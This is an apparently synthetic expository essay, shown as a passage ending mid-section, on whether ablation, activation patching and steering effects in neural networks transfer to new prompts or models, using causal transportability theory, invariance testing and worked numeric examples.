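# Do Interventions on Neural Network Internals Work the Same Way in New Settings?

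## Interventions on network internals and what it means for an effect to carry over

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers with access to the network's internals can pause this computation, change some of the activations, and let it continue. If the output changes, the altered activations had some causal role in producing it. These interventions are a main tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal components responsible for it. For instance, researchers use them to locate where a language model retrieves a fact or to make a model refuse requests more often.

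Each experiment has a setting, which consists of a model, a set of inputs, a task and a way of scoring the output. People usually want conclusions that apply beyond that setting. For example, they may want to conclude that a component handles factual recall, after testing it on forty prompts about landmarks in one small model. Whether an effect found in a source setting still holds in a target setting is a separate question, and a few definitions are needed to make it clear.

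### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture used in current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position as a vector, often with thousands of entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

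Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the starting vector plus everything the components so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into one number for every token in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A common way to score a model is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.

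### Ablation, patching and steering

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of some component on input $x$. Ablation replaces that activation with something uninformative, to see what depends on it. The usual replacements are zero, the average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, or the value from an input drawn at random:

$$f(x) \leftarrow 0, \qquad f(x) \leftarrow \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x')], \qquad f(x) \leftarrow f(x'), \; x' \sim \mathcal{D}.$$

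Ablation methods include zero, mean and resample ablation. In zero ablation, a researcher might set one attention head's output to zero on the prompt "The Colosseum is in" and check whether the logit for "Rome" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

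Activation patching also copies an activation from another run, but the experimenter chooses the other input, $\tilde{x}$, on purpose:

$$f(x) \leftarrow f(\tilde{x}).$$

In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, one saves the MLP outputs on "The Louvre is in", inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and looks for a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The choice of $\tilde{x}$ settles what the experiment can detect. A patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would find the components that deal with the language of the prompt, and would pass over those that deal with the landmark. (Names vary in the literature. Some authors call patching "interchange" or "resample" ablation; in what follows, ablation means a random donor and patching a chosen one.)

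Patching effects can be very large. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a recording of rain through a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They replaced the first feed-forward block's activation with the one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching the second or the third block also changed the answer. This is only one pair of recordings, and the size of the jump doesn't show how other pairs would behave.

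Steering adds a direction to the residual stream $h$ and overwrites nothing:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ its strength. One might add a "refusal" direction at a middle layer and count how often the model then declines harmless requests. The most common way to build $v$ is to subtract averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions $x$ in which one answer, $y_+$, shows the behaviour of interest and the other, $y_-$, does not. They recorded the residual stream at layer $L$ on the answer token for both, and took the mean difference:

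$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-) \in \mathcal{D}} \big[ a_L(x, y_+) - a_L(x, y_-) \big].$$

They also randomised whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled "A" or "B", so that the vector would not simply be a direction for the letter A.

Ablation and patching differ from steering in a way that matters for transfer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) distinguishes interventions that fix a variable to a value from those that edit the mechanism producing it. Zero ablation is the first kind, because it sets a component to zero on every input. Steering is the second kind, because it adds a vector to the residual stream, which still varies with the input.

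One might conclude that ablation is the more uniform of the two, the same operation everywhere. It isn't, because how much an ablation removes depends on what was there. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, worked this out for neurons that carry much of a model's true-or-false verdict, in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite truth value, and placed the neuron's activation on a scale $\lambda$. At $+1$ the neuron has its normal value, at $-1$ the value it takes on the partner statement, and at 0 it sits midway. Any replacement value $u$ then has a position

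$$\lambda(u) = \frac{2(m-u)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the normal one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = -3$, well past what a swap with the false statement would do. If the activations are 1 and −1 instead, zero gives $\lambda = 0$ and removes exactly the difference between true and false. So the instruction "set this neuron to zero" is drastic on some inputs and mild on others, and a new dataset can change its strength without anyone touching the code. Nor can one simply rescale the results: Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight-line responses between −1 and +1, but the responses saturated beyond −1.

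### The intervention effect is relative to a setting

With these tools in place, the intervention effect is the average change in a chosen metric between the altered run and the unaltered run. For an intervention $I$, input distribution $\mathcal{D}$, metric $s$ and model $M$:

$$\text{Effect}(I;\, \mathcal{D}, s, M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s(M_I(x)) - s(M(x)) \,\big].$$

Here $M_I$ is the model with the intervention in place. All three items after the semicolon are part of the definition, so an "effect of head 9.6" is undefined until the prompts, metric and model are specified.

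The measured effect is an average over inputs, which can hide large differences between them. When Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions, they found several behaviours for which the steering vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. A new dataset with a different mix of inputs can therefore change the average, or even reverse its sign, while the network responds to each question just as before.

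The choice of metric can change how large an effect appears. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy may not change until the right answer overtakes the wrong one, and then it changes all at once. They prefer the logit difference because the residual stream is a sum, and each addition to it changes the logit difference by a fairly definite amount. But when a model strongly favours the wrong answer, a patch that merely damages the model brings the two logits closer together, which looks like an improvement. If the source experiment reports logit differences and the target experiment reports accuracy, an apparent failure to transfer may come entirely from the difference in metric.

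An intervention developed in one model may be undefined in another. For example, researchers cannot add a vector with 4,096 entries to a residual stream of a different width.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a single experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. If replacing an activation makes a model refuse, the experiment shows that "intervening here changes refusal under tested conditions". It does not show that this is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). This seems right, and it applies to almost every result in the field.

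### Four things that might carry over

People use the word "transfer" in quite different senses when they talk about interventions. At least four things can carry over from one setting to another, separately or together.

- The recipe for building the intervention. Tan and colleagues steered two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, with the same mean-difference procedure, but they computed new vectors for each and chose the layer afresh (13 in Llama, 21 in Qwen). Success here means that the method works in both. No vector has moved.
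- The place. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters picked the 0.1% of neurons that scored highest for one task, ablated them, and measured the loss of accuracy on a different task. Only the list of neurons carried over.
- The vector itself, added unchanged in the new setting. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), for example, the experimenters took steering vectors trained on one model and inserted them into relatives of the same depth and width.
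- The strength. A vector may point the right way in the target and still need a larger or smaller $\alpha$.

Locations are hard to match between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the number of a head within its layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share an architecture and training data. Relative depth and a head's relation to other components are more plausible ways to match heads. In small models that differed only in their random starting point, Trott found that heads attending to the previous token developed at very similar points in training, but in less consistent locations.

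The problem is worse for vectors, since a copied vector can silently reverse. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that in a widely used type of transformer, the entries of the residual stream can be renumbered, and any of their signs flipped, without changing what the model computes. Coordinate 17 in one model may correspond to minus coordinate 203 in another, so raising coordinate 17 in both would do two unrelated things. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep the base's numbering, so this is chiefly a problem between models trained separately.

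The strength an intervention needs can change with the setting. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in single-turn chat and then inside an agent scaffold, where the model works over several turns with tools. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering reached half its full effect at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in the scaffold. For one of the Qwen2.5-7B vectors, that strength fell from 33.0 in chat to 20.6 in the scaffold. The units are also specific to each model, and the top of the useful range varied from 13 in one model to 4,096 in another, so a strength copied between models is close to meaningless.

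### Sign, size and the transfer ratio

An effect can keep its sign in the target setting but change in size. For some purposes, the sign is enough. To argue that a head contributes to a task on new prompts, one needs to show that ablating it also hurts performance on those prompts, by any amount. But a developer who has tuned a steering strength to get a certain refusal rate needs the size to carry over as well.

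Size raises the question of what to compare it with. The obvious yardstick is the effect in the source, but settings differ in how far any intervention can move them. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the effect of a vector depended mainly on the setting in which the experimenters applied it, and much less on the setting in which they had trained it. A fairer yardstick is therefore what a vector built in the target itself can do there. The transfer ratio is

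$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{effect in the target of the vector from the source}}{\text{effect in the target of a vector built in the target}}.$$

Suppose a carried vector moves the logit difference by 0.6 in the target, and the target's own (native) vector moves it by 1.2. The ratio of the two effects is 0.5. If the carried vector had an effect of 3.0 in the source, it has kept only a fifth of that effect, but much of the loss occurs because the target is harder to move, which also limits the native vector. A ratio of 1 means the carried vector has the same effect as the native one. If the native vector's effect is positive, a negative ratio means the carried vector moves the logit difference in the wrong direction. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the native vector may not be the best available.

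Several groups use this quantity or a close variant. Tan and colleagues' "relative steerability" is the same fraction, with each effect measured as the slope of the logit difference over seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* uses a score that is 1 for the recipient model's own vectors and 0 for no vector. Pinto's ratio looks similar but measures something different. It divides a vector's effect in the agent scaffold by its effect in chat, so it does not separate the vector's quality from the responsiveness of the two contexts.

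The ratio is unreliable when the target's own effect is near zero. Suppose the native vector moves the logit difference by 0.02 and the carried one moves it by 0.06, each with an error of about 0.05. The ratio is 3, but a second sample of prompts might put the native effect at −0.02, which would make the ratio −3. Neither ratio is informative, because the error in the native effect is larger than the effect itself. Tan and colleagues dropped cases with a native steerability below 0.25 for this reason. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* points out that a null result for the carried vector is also ambiguous in such a target, because there may be little effect there to transfer. It is therefore sensible to report both effects and their errors alongside the ratio.

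A ratio measured at one strength may also not hold at another. Pinto recomputed his chat-to-agent ratio over a range of strengths and got values from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.877 down to 0.590 in one test on OLMo-2-7B. In all five cases that he could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether a model counted as amplifying or weakening the steering depended on the strength chosen. The transfer ratio compares two vectors in one setting rather than one vector in two settings, but it has the same weakness whenever the two response curves are not proportional. A slope over several strengths helps somewhat, though Pinto objects, with some justification, that a slope over a fixed window still depends on where the window lies.

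### Fresh samples and new settings

Most papers test their interventions on held-out data, which provides only limited evidence of generalisation. Tan and colleagues, for example, split each dataset into 40% for building the vector, 10% for choosing settings such as the layer, and 50% for testing. Success on the test questions shows that the vector does not depend on the particular questions used to build it. More questions would give a more precise estimate of the vector's effect, but only for the same distribution and format.

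Training and held-out examples share the quirks of their common format. Even with the answer letters randomised, Tan and colleagues found that a model could be much easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had a particular label, such as "B", and the preferred letter varied between datasets. An average over held-out examples includes this effect, so it doesn't show how steering will work without the letters.

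Testing transport requires deliberately changing the setting. Tan and colleagues did this by building a vector under a plain prompt and applying it where the user's message told the model to suppress the behaviour. A drop in the effect there is not due to sampling error, and no amount of extra data from the plain prompt would be enough to predict it. That would require knowing how the two settings differ and whether the effect depends on those differences. Causal inference has a formal method for this, in which researchers mark the differences on a diagram of the system (a selection diagram) and use it to derive whether the source experiments suffice. Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability research has so far made little use of this method.

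## What causal theory requires before an effect can be transported

Selection diagrams extend structural causal models, which describe a system by giving one equation for each variable. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, build such a model from background variables $U$, whose values come from outside, a probability distribution $P(U)$ over them, and a set of observed variables. Each observed variable has a function that computes it from its direct causes and its own background variables. One of their examples has three equations:

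$$z = f_Z(u_Z), \qquad x = f_X(z, u_X), \qquad y = f_Y(x, u_Y).$$

Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal diagram $Z \to X \to Y$. The absence of an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$ means that changing $z$ makes no difference to $y$ as long as $x$ and $u_Y$ stay the same.

The do-operator represents an intervention. Applying $do(x)$ replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ in the altered model.

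In a neural network, the activations are the observed variables, the trained weights fix the functions, and the prompt supplies the background variables. Networks fit this scheme better than most things scientists study, because anyone with the weights can run the functions exactly, whereas epidemiologists have to guess at theirs. Zero ablation, which replaces a function with the constant zero, is a standard do-operation. Steering edits the function instead, which statisticians call a soft intervention. The arguments below apply to both, so $do(x)$ stands for either.

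### Three levels of causal claim

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues illustrate with refusal. A question at the first level, association, is whether some activation tends to be high when the model refuses. A question at the second, intervention, is whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A question at the third, counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where a jailbreak worked.

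Evidence from one level does not settle questions at a higher one. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give an example in which association and intervention point in opposite directions. Suppose a clinic gives treatment A to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment B to the rest. Put age on a scale from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly along it. Patients recover on A if their age is below 0.4, and on B if it is below 0.3. Everyone on A is at 0.8 or above, so none of them recover, while 37.5% of the patients on B do. The records favour B. Yet if the clinic gave everyone A, 40% would recover, against 30% if it gave everyone B. (Park and Lee leave the size of B's disadvantage open; 0.1 is one value in their range.)

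Probe results, like the clinic's records, can show a correlation where there is no causal effect. An activation may predict refusal only because violent vocabulary raises the activation and also leads to refusals by some other route. Papers often blur the difference between correlation and causation. Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the published claims they examined could be read as stronger than the evidence supported.

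Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable at present. That seems too strong for simple edits, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the output. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the output would have been if the network had represented a request as harmless, an experimenter must first know which change to the activations would make the network represent it that way.

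### Selection diagrams and the condition for transport

Transport is mostly a problem at the level of intervention. The experimenter has intervened in the source, can only observe the target, and wants to know $P^*(y \mid do(x))$, the distribution of $y$ in the target when $x$ is set by intervention. Pearl and Bareinboim call this quantity transportable if it can be uniquely computed from experiments and observations in the source and observations in the target, in every model that fits the diagram.

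The diagram therefore has to show how the settings may differ. A selection diagram does this by starting from the causal diagram that the settings share and adding a node $S$ with an arrow into each variable whose function, or the distribution of whose background variables, might differ between them. Leaving out an $S$ node is a stronger commitment than adding one, because it assumes that the mechanism is the same in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers like to discuss threats to generalisation publicly while keeping their assumptions private, and a selection diagram makes those assumptions explicit.

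Now let $Z$ be some measured variables, such as features of the prompt. The effect at each value of $Z$ is the same in both settings if $X$ and $Z$ block every path from the $S$ nodes to $Y$, once one has deleted the arrows into $X$:

$$(S \perp Y \mid X, Z)_{G_{\overline{X}}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad P^*(y \mid do(x), z) = P(y \mid do(x), z).$$

$X$ and $Z$ block a path if one of them lies on it and has an arrow on the path pointing away from it. They also block a path if two of its arrows point into the same variable and neither that variable nor anything it influences belongs to $X$ or $Z$. Pearl and Bareinboim call a $Z$ that passes this test S-admissible, and they call an effect directly transportable if it is identical in both settings. If the test succeeds without any $Z$, the overall average carries over unchanged.

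This happens, for example, when the only $S$ node points into $X$ itself. The experimenter overrides the function for $X$, so it no longer matters that the function differed. In networks, however, the output under an ablation can carry over even when the ablation's effect does not. Suppose fine-tuning has changed only one attention head. With that head set to zero, the old and new models produce identical outputs. But the intervention effect, as defined earlier, subtracts the output of the unaltered run, which differs between the two models.

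### The reweighting formula

When $Z$ is S-admissible and its value is settled before the intervention, the average result in the target follows in three steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) && \text{(averaging over groups)} \\
&= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z) && \text{(the intervention cannot change } Z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z) && (Z \text{ is S-admissible}).
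\end{aligned}
$$

In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. Every term with a do-operator then comes from the source, Los Angeles. The only data they need from the target, New York, are the age shares, which they can observe without running an experiment there.

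The intervention effect is a difference between two averages. If the groups' averages for the unaltered run also match across settings, the same steps give

$$\text{Effect}^* = \sum_z \text{Effect}(z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here is an invented example with steering. A vector raises the probability of some behaviour by 0.30 on plain prompts, and lowers it by 0.10 on prompts that contain a conflicting instruction. The source dataset is 80% plain and 20% conflicting, while the target is 30% plain and 70% conflicting:

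$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{source:}\quad & 0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times (-0.10) = +0.22 \\
\text{target:}\quad & 0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times (-0.10) = +0.02
\end{aligned}
$$

The drop comes entirely from the mix of prompts, so we can predict it by counting the prompts in the target, without steering anything there. By the same formula, the effect changes sign when 75% of the prompts in a dataset are conflicting.

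### Choosing the variables to reweight by

The formula is easy to misuse. In a variation on the two-city example, the researchers have no record of age and reweight by language proficiency, which goes with age but has no influence on the treatment or the outcome. If New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, people with the same score are of different ages in the two cities and respond differently, so the effects measured for each score in Los Angeles are wrong for New York. If the cities also have the same age distribution, the overall average effect carries over without adjustment. If the scores differ instead because the ages do, the average needs adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that the recorded data can be identical in these cases, so researchers can choose the right formula only if they know where the difference comes from.

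Prompt length could play the same role in a steering experiment. Suppose 90% of the long prompts in the source contain a conflicting instruction. With the numbers above, the average effect on long prompts is $0.1 \times 0.30 + 0.9 \times (-0.10) = -0.06$. In the target, prompts might be long because they quote a document. If none of them contained a conflicting instruction, the effect on them would be +0.30. Reweighting by length would still use the source estimate of $-0.06$ for these prompts, which has the wrong sign.

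Variables that the intervention can affect need a different formula. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a biological marker that lies between a drug and a disease. Because the drug changes the marker, the weights must be $P^*(z \mid do(x))$, the distribution of the marker in the target under treatment. In a network, the intervention can likewise affect the first word of the reply and the activations in later layers. Features of the prompt and activations in layers before the intervention do not need this formula, because the intervention cannot affect them.

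Some diagrams allow no transport formula. According to *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), an average causal effect is transportable exactly when the three algebraic rules of the do-calculus can rewrite it so that $S$ appears only in terms without a do-operator. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) provides a graphical criterion for arbitrary diagrams. A verdict of "not transportable" is therefore a proof that no formula exists under the diagram's assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim allow for any variable to change the size of the effect, so a researcher who is willing to make further assumptions that rule out some of these interactions can transport more.

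### New prompts for a frozen network

When only the inputs change, the selection diagram for a network is very simple. The weights are frozen, so every function from the prompt up to the logits is the same in both settings. The only $S$ node points at the prompt. For a single prompt $p$, write

$$\tau(p) = s(M_I(p)) - s(M(p)).$$

With a fixed metric and no random sampling, the effect $\tau(p)$ on a prompt $p$ is the same whichever dataset $p$ comes from, so the whole prompt is always S-admissible. This is almost useless because most of the target's prompts never appear in the source. Experimenters have to sort prompts into groups $z$ and hope that the average effect in each group, $\sum_p \tau(p)\,P(p \mid z)$, carries over. That average can differ between datasets even when the network is the same, because the mix of prompts within a group can differ.

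Apart from sampling error, a wrong prediction for new inputs therefore has two possible sources. One is an unmeasured effect modifier. In the steering example, suppose the vector lowers the behaviour by 0.30 when the conflicting instruction is in the system message (the developer's standing instructions, which precede the conversation) and has no effect when it is in the user's message. If a third of the source's conflicting prompts have the instruction in the system message, the average effect on conflicting prompts is −0.10, as before. If all of the target's conflicting prompts have it there, the true effect in the target is $0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times (-0.30) = -0.12$, whereas the formula predicted +0.02.

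The other error arises when the target includes a kind of input that the source never covered. Suppose 10% of the target's prompts are in a language missing from the source, and the rest keep the 30/70 mix. The covered prompts contribute $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$ to the average effect. The metric is a probability, so the average effect on the remaining tenth could lie anywhere between −1 and +1. The total therefore lies between −0.082 and +0.118. More source data would not narrow this interval unless it included the missing language.

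These conclusions hold only if the intervention and the metric are the same in both settings. Recomputing a mean ablation's average on the new dataset changes the intervention. A new task often uses a new metric, which changes the last function in the chain even though everything below it stays the same. In an agent scaffold, tool replies come from outside the network, so they are another mechanism that may differ.

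### A change of model

A different model can differ in any of its functions, so without further knowledge every activation needs an $S$ node. Pearl and Bareinboim mention this extreme case, in which no mechanism can be assumed to be the same in both settings. No experimental finding from the source can then be transferred to the target by derivation.

Transport may be easier to justify between two versions of one model. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the layers below the point of steering. For a single next-token prediction, everything above that point depends only on the residual stream there, at all positions, and the functions above it are unchanged. The state of the residual stream is then S-admissible, and the remaining question is whether the source covered the states that occur in the target. This argument fails if fine-tuning changed the later layers. Models trained separately don't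 even share a diagram, because there is no given correspondence between their heads or coordinates. If steering vectors do carry over between such models, that is an empirical finding about how training turns out, which can't be derived from a diagram drawn beforehand.

### Testing for invariance

All of this assumes that someone knows which mechanisms differ. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start instead from data gathered in several environments and look for relations that stay the same. Their assumption is that some set $S^*$ of predictors determines the outcome by the same rule in every environment $e$:

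$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e),$$

where the noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of those predictors and has the same distribution everywhere. (In this method $S$ stands for a set of variables and has nothing to do with selection nodes.) The direct causes of $Y$ form such a set if nothing has interfered with $Y$ itself and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

The procedure takes every possible subset of the predictors and tests whether the distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in all environments. It keeps the subsets that pass, and its answer is the variables that all of them have in common. If only {1, 2} and {1, 3} pass, the answer is variable 1. There is a simple guarantee. The true set $S^*$ passes its own test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate of the test. Whenever it passes, the common part cannot contain anything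 outside it. So

$$P(\hat{S} \subseteq S^*) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

The experimenter doesn't need to know which variables were intervened on in each environment, or how. In one example from gene-knockout experiments, the activity of gene YMR321C varies more under interventions on other genes than in the observational data. After accounting for the activity of gene YPL273W, the difference is no longer statistically significant. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause, but the method reports it only if every other set of candidate causes that passes the same test also includes it.

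The guarantee protects against false causes, but the method can miss true ones as a result. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the answer is always empty. The answer is often empty when environments resemble one another too, because many subsets pass and they may have no variable in common. It can also be empty because the mechanism of $Y$ itself has changed, which makes every subset fail. An empty answer is therefore not evidence that the outcome has no causes. Hidden variables can make an incorrect subset pass, although Peters and colleagues show that, under some conditions, any variables reported by mistake are at least indirect causes of the outcome. The method is also hard to apply to networks because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 activations already give about a million.

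The idea behind the method is still useful for steering and ablation. An experimenter can treat several prompt datasets as environments and check whether the effect within each group of prompts is the same in every dataset. If the effects differ by more than sampling error, the grouping has missed a modifier. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the check can detect only modifiers that varied between the datasets.

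An invariance test can also miss a mechanism that the settings share. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, construct an example with digits. In the source, $Y$ is $X_1 - X_2$ plus some noise, modulo 10. In the target, it is $X_3 - X_2$ plus the same noise, modulo 10. The operation is the same, but no subset of $X_1, X_2, X_3$ predicts $Y$ in the same way in both settings, so an invariance test finds nothing. Someone who knows which digits feed into $Y$ can learn subtraction from the source and apply it in the target, with $X_3$ in place of $X_1$. Something similar could happen in a transformer if a head copies a name from the second word in one prompt format and from the tenth in another. An analysis by word position would show a change, although the head does the same job. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also find that if the mechanism that produces $Y$ may itself have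 changed, source data do not help, and the error falls only as fast as target data come in.

### One map between two causal models

Pearl and Bareinboim's method deals with one quantity at a time and returns either a formula or a proof that there is none. This is little help when no formula exists, or when there are no target data to put into it. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, address both situations by comparing whole models. They look for one map $\tau$ that turns the source's behaviour into the target's under every intervention $\iota$ of interest:

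$$\tau_{\#} P_s^{(\iota)} = P_t^{(\iota)} \quad \text{for all } \iota.$$

The left side is the distribution obtained by sampling from the source under intervention $\iota$ and applying $\tau$ to each sample. If such a map exists, it transports every causal effect in that family.

The condition is restrictive mainly because one map must work for all interventions. If the map could involve randomness and differ from one intervention to the next, a suitable map would always exist, since it could ignore its input and draw from the target's distribution. A good fit on a single intervention is therefore very weak evidence that two models correspond. Felekis and colleagues focus mainly on a stricter kind of map, which handles each variable separately and leaves variables unchanged if their mechanisms have not changed.

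Model-level transport is more demanding than transport of single effects, and Felekis and colleagues call the difference the compatibility gap. Suppose, in an invented example, that a switch $X$ influences an outcome $Y$, with no hidden common cause. In the source, $Y$ occurs half the time whether $X$ is on or off. In the target, it occurs 80% of the time with $X$ on and 30% with $X$ off. Both target figures can be calculated from the target's observational records, so each effect is transportable in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense. But no map that acts on $Y$ alone can turn the same 50% into both 80% and 30%.

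When no exact map exists, Felekis and colleagues find the best approximate one and bound its error. They first set limits on how far the changed mechanisms and the background distributions may differ from the source. They then search for the map with the smallest worst-case error across all targets within those limits, and convert that error into an interval around the transported value. The interval is certified to contain the true effect for every such target. The interval in the missing-language example above was so wide because it was calculated without any assumptions about the uncovered prompts. A justified limit on how differently the model behaves on those prompts would narrow it.

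They tested the method on synthetic data, with and without hidden common causes, and on one ecological dataset. The intervals contained the true value when the neighbourhood was large enough to cover the actual shift. A version that uses a declared direction for the shift gave intervals several times narrower than the general version's where both were informative, and the general version's intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful. They did not test the method on neural network internals, where there are reasons to expect difficulty. Their learning algorithm is for linear models with additive noise, and a transformer is not such a model. The method also needs a shared set of variables, a known list of changed mechanisms and a defensible limit on the size of the change. One might manage the first two for a fine-tuned model and its base, but nobody currently has any of the three for models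 trained separately.

### Whether a measured effect identifies an internal variable

The discussion so far has taken the variables as given. In interpretability research, finding them is usually part of the experiment's purpose, and Joshi and colleagues argue that an effect measured in one setting doesn't single them out. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every other value for it, but often the evidence is consistent with a whole class of explanations. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

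A vector $v$ can make refusals more frequent even if the network has no refusal variable along $v$. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well. Patching has the same limitation, because other components might also change the output, and the behaviour might survive without the patched ones.

Two vectors can have the same effect on the source prompts and different effects on the target prompts. In a toy example, a residual stream has two coordinates. On the source prompts, a small change to the stream shifts the logit difference by the change in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate has no effect. The vectors $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (1, 2)$ then both have an effect of +1, so no experiment on those prompts can distinguish them by their effects. On the target prompts, the logit difference shifts by the change in the first coordinate minus the change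 in the second, so $v_1$ still gives +1 but $v_2$ gives −1. Two research groups could each have published one of these vectors as "the refusal direction" on equally good evidence, but only the effect of $v_1$ would carry over to the target prompts.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, taken from Nanda and colleagues (2025). The reply is that researchers should pick proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by behaviour on those tasks, whether or not the methods find the network's true variables. This has some force, since meaningless structure can easily score well on measures of internal features. Joshi and colleagues cite a finding that automated explanations of features can score highly even on random structure.

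Joshi and colleagues answer that this reply assumes what it is meant to avoid. Success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. In the toy calculation, the proxy is steering on the source prompts, and both vectors pass it. Their real example is probes built on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to re-express activations as a small number of active features. These probes failed when the input distribution shifted. They think the training data had not constrained the features enough to determine which would generalise.

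The two positions are closer than this exchange suggests. The pragmatists are right that the reweighting formula does not require anyone to know what a vector represents. If a developer keeps the vector fixed, has measured its effect on every relevant kind of prompt and knows the mix of prompts in the target setting, the prediction holds even if the vector blends five concepts. But the developer must know which kinds of prompt are relevant, and cannot learn this from a proxy task that never varies the relevant feature. The formula gives no prediction for inputs outside the source's coverage, where some account of the internal mechanism is one of the few grounds for making one.

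Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing provides part of what reliable deployment requires, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework can predict failures in advance. They suggest trying it on model editing. Researchers who edit a model to change a stored fact often find that the old answer returns when they rephrase the question, and Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to unexamined transport assumptions. It is still unclear whether those researchers could have used the formal criteria to predict which phrasings an edit would work for.

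## Small networks and trained tasks whose mechanism is known

If researchers know how a network computes its output, they can predict which properties of an input will change an intervention's effect. In the simplest case, this prediction requires only a little algebra.

### One component with a linear read-out

Suppose a component adds the vector $c(x)$ to the residual stream on input $x$, and the score is a weighted sum of the stream's entries with fixed weights $w$. Everything the rest of the network contributes cancels when we subtract the unaltered run. On a single input, the effects are

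$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero ablation:}\quad & -w\cdot c(x) \\
\text{mean ablation:}\quad & w\cdot(\bar{c} - c(x)) \\
\text{patching from } x'\text{:}\quad & w\cdot(c(x') - c(x)) \\
\text{steering:}\quad & \alpha\, w\cdot v
\end{aligned}
$$

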